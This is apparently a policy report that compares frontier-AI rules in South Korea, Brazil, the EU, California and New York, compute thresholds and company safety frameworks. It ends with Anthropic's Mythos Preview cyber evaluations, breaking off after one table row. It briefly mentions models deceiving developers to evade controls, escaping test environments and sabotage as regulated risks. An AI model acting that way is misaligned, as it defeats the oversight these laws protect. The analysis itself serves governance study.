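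The extra conditions correct only one of the two errors a compute threshold can cause. The "state-of-the-art" condition can exempt ordinary models that pass 10^26 operations, but a dangerous model trained with less computation is still not covered, however badly it does in safety tests. Park makes the related objection that a model's abilities now depend on the computation it uses while answering as well as the amount used to train it.

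The third condition requires a judgement about risk, which makes the rule more sensible but less certain than one based on computing power alone. A developer has to decide whether its system could cause widespread harm before the duty to assess such harm begins, so a developer that wants to avoid the duty has some room to argue that it doesn't apply.

### Whether any model qualifies

In January 2026 the government held that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, Jie reported. The ministry does not appear to have named one since.

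That position is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of training compute. Park cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group, of about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which are five times and almost four times the threshold. Park calls such estimates speculative, and developers rarely publish the true numbers. The government may have distrusted the estimates, or it may have thought the models failed one of the other conditions. If the latter, those conditions greatly narrow the rule's scope, since both models were among the largest of their time.

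Park also reports that no Korean model had reached the threshold, so Article 32 would apply first to foreign developers, most of them probably American. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems affect people in South Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. One test of size is an average of a million daily users in the country.

### The pause on fines

The ministry has suspended most investigations and fines under the Act from January 2026 until at least January 2027, even for companies that the Act clearly covers. It makes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Officials told reporters that they might extend the pause.

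The legal duties still apply during the pause. Eichen notes that the ministry can still order a company to correct a violation, but without routine investigations it will often not know that one has occurred. This arrangement is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because the exception applies mainly after people have been harmed, while Article 32 is meant to find the danger before then.

The fines are small in any case, at no more than 30 million won, or about $20,000. According to the law firm Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A developer that skips its risk assessment therefore pays nothing unless it refuses a ministry order to do one. Even the maximum fine is negligible for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The ministry's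 power to suspend an unsafe service is a more serious threat, because the developer could lose its Korean customers.

### One product under both sets of rules

The two sets of duties can apply to the same product. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that meets all three conditions of Article 32, and another firm builds it into a recruitment service that rejects applicants without human review. The developer has to manage the model's risks under Article 32. The recruitment service is high-impact, so Articles 33 to 35 also apply. If the developer sold the recruitment service, it would have both sets of duties.

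The second firm's position is more complicated because, as Eichen reads the ministry's guidance, a firm that integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as a developer of that system. It then has a developer's duties under Article 34 in addition to those it already had. Under the guidance on Article 32, a downstream company can also become responsible for the model's safety if it integrates the model with high-impact AI or changes a third or more of the model's parameters.

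A recruitment firm could thus have to assess whether a frontier model might help someone build a weapon. The firm is poorly placed to do this, because its expertise is in hiring and it has probably never seen the model's training data. The requirement would make some sense if the firm had retrained the model and changed what it could do, but using the model to rank applicants does not make it more able to help build weapons.

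Unlike Eichen, Park finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines properly settle how duties move when a company changes a system, or whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact rules. The presidential AI council has asked the ministry to exempt general-purpose models explicitly and to change the protected group from "users" to "affected persons". If the ministry exempts these models, the two sets of rules will be more clearly separated, with Article 32 covering the model and the high-impact rules covering the recruitment service.

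### Proposed amendments in South Korea

One bill to amend the Act would classify dangerous models more directly, by letting the state designate and manage those that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors, ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, argue that the present law has no adequate system for handling high-risk models. The bill is one of nine amendments that 안 (2026) counted between 22 June and 3 August 2026 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

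Designation would let officials act on evidence of what a model can do, even if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. To get that evidence, they would need access to the model and people able to test it. Another of the bills would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to other systems.

In November the presidential council decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones. But the council wants a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

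### Brazil's bans and high-risk uses

Unlike the Korean Act and the EU's list of banned practices, Brazil's bill would ban autonomous weapons, which it classes as an "excessive risk". Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) also lists in this class subliminal techniques for influencing behaviour, systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to induce harmful behaviour, and real-time facial recognition in public places, which the bill would still allow in specific situations. Vilela, a Brazilian columnist, adds crime prediction.

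High-risk uses would remain legal but require an algorithmic impact assessment. Brasil de Fato's examples are self-driving vehicles, water and electricity supply, selection processes such as university entrance exams, investigation and security services, health, and education. Most of these also appear in some form on the Korean list. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reports that the bill would set up a national system for regulating AI.

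Vilela quotes the weapons ban, which covers systems that "select and attack targets without human intervention". This use-case rule avoids the problem with listing chemical weapons as a use of chatbots, because a company that builds an autonomous weapon knows it is building one and has to tell its customers what the weapon does.

However, the words "without human intervention" leave a gap. *Implicações legais do uso da inteligência artificial para autonomia do armamento* (2025), an article in a Brazilian navy journal, describes three arrangements that military writers distinguish. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves or supervises the attacks. The ban clearly covers this last arrangement, but a manufacturer could argue that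 it does not cover a supervised weapon, even if the supervisor has only two seconds to react.

A national-defence exemption would weaken the ban far more. Armed forces are the most likely buyers of such weapons, and if the final law does not apply to them, the ban will mainly restrain the police and private users. The Korean Act's exclusion of defence shows how easily a general AI law can leave out the weapons that could do the most harm. In May 2024, before the Senate voted, the Brazilian digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) called an earlier draft's provisions on autonomous weapons surprisingly permissive. That draft prohibited "implementation and use", which may not stop a company from developing a weapon.

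### The bill's progress

Brazil's Senate records that it approved the AI bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The Senate vote was symbolic, meaning individual votes were not recorded, but three senators declared their opposition.

In the last confirmed step, in June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and made it conditional on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Prior agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes would normally go back to the Senate. The bans and the high-risk list may still change before the bill becomes law.

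### Catastrophic risks under the two countries' rules

South Korea's list of high-impact uses mainly addresses accidents. It includes electricity, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport, where a failure could kill many people, and Article 34 would require human oversight and emergency stops. But the guideline covers electricity and water only when AI runs the supply without human control. A system that advises a human operator might not count as high-impact, even though an operator who followed its bad advice could also cause a blackout.

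Under the Act, protection against deliberate misuse of a general assistant depends on Article 32. That includes misuse for weapons design and cyberattacks, because neither is a listed area. Adding them to the list by decree would help little as long as companies classify their systems largely by intended purpose.

Loss of control falls mostly under Article 32 too. The high-impact rules could help if operators lost control of an AI system inside a power station, but they don't cover a model that escapes from a developer's test environment. Article 32 might not apply there either. Eichen describes a developer under the Act as a company that "develops and provides" AI, so the Act may not cover a model that its maker has never offered to anyone. The government said in January 2026 that Article 32 applied to no model.

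In Brazil, the bill's listed uses would cover accidents in electricity, water and transport, and its ban would cover autonomous weapons if the final law applies to the armed forces. The bans on subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerable people could also prevent some forms of mass manipulation. None of these provisions would cover a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, or a model that breaks into computers or evades its developer's control. Protection against those dangers would depend on any duties the final law places on general-purpose models.

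## Laws that classify models: the European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act includes duties for general-purpose models, in a chapter that legislators added during negotiations. California and New York have since passed laws that also classify models. All three laws use training compute as a trigger, but it matters much more in the two state laws than in the EU's.

### Why the EU added a class for models

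The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, classified AI systems by their purpose and had no separate rules for the models inside them. This suited products such as hiring tools, which are made for a known purpose. EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the chatbot's success made the gap in the draft obvious. People used ChatGPT to write essays, ask medical questions and write code, so it had no single purpose to classify.

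A firm that adds a licensed model to its hiring tool can't see the training data and may be unable to correct the model's faults. One fault could also affect hundreds of products at once. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore proposed duties for model developers, instead of leaving all responsibility with the companies that build products on their models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct in place of binding rules, partly to protect European developers.

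In December 2023, the negotiators settled on two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have heavier duties.

### Article 51 and the 10^25 presumption

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

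Because no agreed test for high-impact capabilities exists, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that exceeding this threshold is sufficient but not necessary. A model trained with less compute can still belong to the class because of its capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve.

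When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable weights;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
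- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

A model's reach and number of users measure exposure more than hazard. They are sensible measures of the risk from a flaw that spreads through thousands of products, but relying on them could lead the Commission to misjudge the risk from weapons, because a handful of users might be enough to cause a disaster.

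The definition of high-impact capabilities has a more serious weakness. Article 3 sets the standard at the level of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it rises as those models improve. Suppose the best model of one year can help a novice make a nerve agent, and a cheap model can do the same three years later. The cheap model is just as dangerous, but by then it may fall short of the legal standard. The Commission could try to designate it for its impact, but would have to show that this impact was equivalent to a leading model's.

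### Contesting the label

A provider can dispute the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

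A provider might win this argument for a model that used a lot of computing power but turned out mediocre. Arguing that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests would probably fail, because refusals don't change what the model can do.

If the Commission itself has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. In both procedures the provider has to make the case, which is sensible because it knows the model better than the officials do.

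### Article 55 and the Code of Practice's four risks

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

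These duties apply regardless of which products use the model. In the running example, the developer of the shared model must check for weapons risks whether its customers use the model to rank applicants or to answer chemistry questions. The high-risk rules did not cover this danger because neither customer sells a product for making weapons.

Article 55 does not specify which risks to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that lists four risks providers must always assess.

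| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Making it much easier for people to develop or use such weapons, or making an attack worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks on computers, including those that run critical infrastructure |
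| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions |

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The four risks in the table cover deliberate misuse and loss of control well, but accidents less well. For example, bad advice from a model to a power-grid operator fits none of the four unless people have lost control of the model or an attacker is involved.

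The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show how it does so. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine providers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

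### California's SB 53

The American threshold of 10^26 operations became prominent through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to *Legal Considerations*, the order defined the models it covered in two ways. The main definition described models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons, could automate powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception. Such models qualified even if the developer had added safeguards. The second definition, used for the order's reporting duties, was a placeholder of 10^26 operations that applied until the Department of Commerce wrote technical criteria, as it was supposed to do.

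California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, made a similar threshold permanent. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) trained using more than 10^26 operations.

The duties apply to frontier developers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the legal definition: a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use 10^26 operations of computing on it. A company can therefore come under the law while its model is still in training. But a firm that downloads another company's frontier model and removes the safeguards doesn't become a frontier developer, because it hasn't used that much computing itself.

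A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must do the following, according to a summary in the National Law Review:

- publish a transparency report;
- report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is involved;
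- give employees a way to report dangers internally and tell them their rights.

California's law also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This matters because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone outside can use it.

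Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the government gains some power to check. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. Its purpose is partly to produce evidence, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is at most 0.2% of any large frontier developer's revenue, so damage to a company's reputation is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

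### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 gives catastrophic risk a precise meaning. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from a single incident, as a second National Law Review summary sets out. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes:

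- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing certain crimes, or a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The chemistry chatbot fits the weapons clause if its help is good enough. But a late amendment exempted risks from information that is already public in substantially the same form, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers therefore don't have to answer for textbook chemistry. If a model assembled a dangerous procedure from facts that are each public, the developer could argue that nothing in the answer was secret, and the state could reply that no public source had the procedure in that form.

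Under SB 53's clause on crimes, an agent's unsupervised attack on a power grid is a catastrophic risk. The same attack appears to fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model step by step, because the attack then has human oversight. The EU Code of Practice covers both cases, because its category for cyber offence includes helping people carry out attacks.

California's definition also leaves out manipulation of the public and damage that builds up over many incidents. It exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which removes many military uses. This leaves a short list of sudden disasters, which companies can test for more easily than systemic risk as the EU defines it, because the EU includes effects on society as a whole.

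### New York's RAISE Act

Lawmakers amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2026 to resemble California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Both states' laws now have the same tests for compute and revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

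The original act identified large developers by their spending on training, which according to Cooley had to be more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Revenue tests are easier to check against a company's accounts, but they leave out a well-funded start-up that has trained a very strong model and hasn't yet sold much.

New York's original definition of a frontier model also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained with a large model or its outputs to have similar abilities. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that a distilled model was included if its computing cost more than $5 million, and that California has no equivalent. This clause addressed a weakness in compute thresholds, because the small model benefits from computing that went into the large one. The amended definition that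 Wiley quotes relies on the 10^26 figure instead.

New York kept some features of its own. The CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework* gives a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will implement the act and can write rules to do so, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Reportable incidents include a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could therefore have to report a model's conduct before anyone was hurt.

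The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General can now seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
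|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Can a model below it qualify? | Yes, by its capabilities or a Commission decision | No | No |
| Company size | No revenue test | More duties above $500 million in revenue | More duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main dangers | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Weapons, unsupervised crimes, evading control | Weapons, unsupervised crimes, evading control |
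| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### How to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate a language model's training compute with a simple formula that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made widely known in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND.

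C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. To predict the next token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for every token.

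Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25.

This is 20% above the EU threshold but about an eighth of the threshold in California and New York, which South Korea also uses. EU law would therefore require the provider to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks, but neither state would classify the model as a frontier model.

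To reach 10^26 operations, the developer could train the same model on about 167 trillion tokens. It could also increase both parameters and tokens about 2.9 times, to 290 billion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. Many models activate only part of their network for each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters, so a model's advertised size can make its training compute look larger than it was.

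The formula covers the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Producing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. Suppose the example model produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. This adds

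8 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^24,

for a total of 2 × 10^25.

A model can pass or miss a threshold depending on which computing the law counts. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, count pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. None of these laws counts the computing a model uses to answer questions after release.

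### Evidence that compute is a poor guide to capability

OpenAI's o1-mini, the small reasoning model from 2024 that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, was an early sign that compute thresholds can miss capable models. But it was strong mainly in coding and mathematics, so a defender of the thresholds could still treat it as an exception.

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 is much harder to dismiss. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 work on the 6ND formula, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quoted Anthropic's further statement that many used "considerably less". The same user reported a clarification on social media that the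 totals include reinforcement learning, so the figures are not low because Anthropic left out that stage of training.

The statement is about most Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier were below the threshold that California and New York use to define it.

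Better training methods seem to be the main reason. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to recent growth in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing fits the idea that developers found ways to get more from each computing operation, though it doesn't prove that these changes caused the faster growth.

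Nesov's reply also shows how more efficient training can take a model below these thresholds. Suppose a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and new methods make training three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations and just avoid the American definition. A second threefold improvement would reduce the figure to about 3.3 × 10^25 and a third to 1.1 × 10^25, both still above the threshold for the EU's presumption, but a fourth would take it below that threshold too. The lower European threshold gives regulators more time, but any fixed threshold will eventually miss models it was meant to cover.

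### The case for compute thresholds

Despite this evidence, compute has advantages that are hard to match. A developer can estimate it before training, in time to plan safety tests and secure its computers, whereas a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute is easy to quantify, hard to manipulate, and more closely correlated with performance than parameter count or dataset size is.

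The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* tells the Department of Technology, when reviewing the state's definitions, to consider whether developers can know early that a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute figure does well on the first two criteria. A rule that covered any model able to give expert help with weapons would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but a company might not know whether it was covered until testing was nearly complete.

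A model's compute is easy for its developer to measure but harder for outsiders to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the Claude models' compute had typically been too high. If skilled outsiders get the figure wrong when they work from public information, a regulator probably has to see the developer's records or monitor its data centres to know whether a model passed the threshold.

Defenders also stress that a compute threshold should only start an inquiry. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer has only had to complete an assessment and some paperwork. But under the California and New York laws, the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no duty to start the inquiry.

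*Legal Considerations* raises the related concern that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A legal threshold for compute gives companies a reason to stay below it. A developer might stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or spend more on computing that the law doesn't count. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its totals low for that reason. Training a good model with less computing saves money, so capable models will fall below the threshold even if no company tries to avoid it.

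### What lower compute means under each law

The EU's Act covers these models fairly well. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be at eight times the EU's threshold, so it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model that surpassed the best existing models with less than 10^25 operations would also be covered, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. But without the automatic presumption, the Commission would first have to notice the model, which would depend largely on the scientific panel and on officials who can run good tests.

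The EU is more likely to include too many models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass the 10^25 threshold, and their providers will have to notify the Commission and argue that their models are exceptions. The Commission can raise the threshold to avoid this, but then efficient models that are dangerous might no longer be automatically presumed to pose systemic risk. It would be wise to keep the threshold low and make exceptions quick to obtain.

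If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 classifies it as a frontier developer, and as a large one because of its revenue. But its smaller models still aren't frontier models. The law requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so it would not require one for the model that used 8 × 10^25 operations. A weapons danger from that model also would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the law's definition of the term refers to frontier models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a company under financial pressure could decide to stop.

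A developer whose models all stay below 10^26 has no duties under SB 53. The California Legislature foresaw part of this problem, writing in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be needed. It did not anticipate that one of the largest developers would advance the frontier with less computing than its definition required.

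New York will have the same gap when its law takes effect. The law's original clause on distilled models would have closed a small part of that gap. The new office can write rules, but *Legal Considerations* explains that a regulation generally can't override a definition in a statute. The office could probably clarify how to count operations, but the state legislature would have to vote again to lower the threshold.

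### Ways to change the threshold

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a possible solution. *Legal Considerations* describes the May 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. This second test would very likely have included the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. But the standard stays fixed at 2024 performance while models improve, so after some years it could cover a large share of ordinary products.

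After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers replaced the performance clause with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The change removed capable models that used little computing, which the clause had covered, as well as models whose computing had become cheap. The governor vetoed that version. Late amendments to SB 53 similarly excluded models below the compute threshold, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

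AI companies have begun to discuss another measure, called pretraining loss. It shows how badly a model predicts text:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t).

Here T is the number of tokens in a test text, and p(t) is the probability that the model assigned to each correct token before receiving it. Perplexity, a related measure, is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to guessing among four equally likely options. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

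Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms, because it falls when an algorithm produces a stronger pretrained model from the same number of operations. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models could have the same loss and very different abilities to break into computers. A legislature that replaced compute with loss would also learn the result later, because a developer can forecast loss before training but can measure it only once training is under way.

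The first official review of California's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, and then every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations, because lawmakers removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's figure by delegated act, which is likely to be faster.

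California may also reduce its reliance on the threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model to be shut down and restrict the use of AI in designing its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations and whether to give smaller developers the same duties as the largest ones.

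## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and US release reviews

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the leading developers also test their models' abilities directly. A developer describes in advance a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold, and says what safeguards it will use once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

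These policies began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide what goes in it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said its older, voluntary framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### The three frameworks in force

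Three frameworks matter most because they cover the strongest American models. As of December 2026, the latest versions are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

OpenAI uses two capability levels. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up new ones.

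| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons; replacing scarce world-leading specialists in developing new ones | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
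| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Critical: doing this to many hardened, critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Autonomy | Systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Under research, with no threshold yet | Early levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
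| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially speeding up AI progress, or fully automating a research team's work at similar cost |

The Google DeepMind column follows the company's September 2025 definitions. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another kind of level, the tracked capability level, in some domains. It also merged misalignment with AI research, according to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

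The companies use similar headings but measure different things. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much expected harm the model adds, which varies with who can use it and how well the targets defend themselves.

Anthropic classifies risk by capability but also takes some account of use. It heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and the autonomy entry covers only systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore be above this threshold inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successor, and below it in a school.

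### From a named danger to a safeguard

To classify its model, the developer of the chemistry chatbot would start with a threat model, which is a specific path from the model to a disaster. In this case, someone with an undergraduate science degree uses the chatbot to make and release a nerve agent. The developer would then describe how much help from the model makes this path a serious danger. Anthropic describes this level as the ability to "significantly help" such people create and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

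Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes testing the model with automated questions, long tasks with tools, probing by outside experts, and trials that measure how much the model helps people. Anthropic runs the automated tests on several snapshots from training, including a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safeguards, and reports the highest score. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user could get from the model after getting past its refusals.

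Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If it compared each model only with the previous one, each increase could look small even as the total uplift became large.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped letting prespecified tests decide the result, partly because they can miss new risks. Its experts now write an analysis of all the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision for the regular Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of Anthropic's models together.

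If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. To guard against known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. It also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards on a model that reaches its High threshold before release.

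### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026, after deciding not to make the model generally available. It made that decision mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, including zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

The standard tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved 35 hacking-competition puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, succeeding in all ten attempts at each. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in real software and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

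A harder test used Firefox 147, a version of the browser with flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash and asked it to develop one into an attack that could copy a secret file. Anthropic ran five trials for each category, 250 in all. A model earned full marks for code execution, meaning it could run its own commands, and half marks for partial control. Anthropic then repeated the test without the two bugs that nearly every successful attack had used. The percentages below come from *Section 3*, an outside transcription of the card's charts.

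| Model | Full or partial success | Same measure without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 85.2% |
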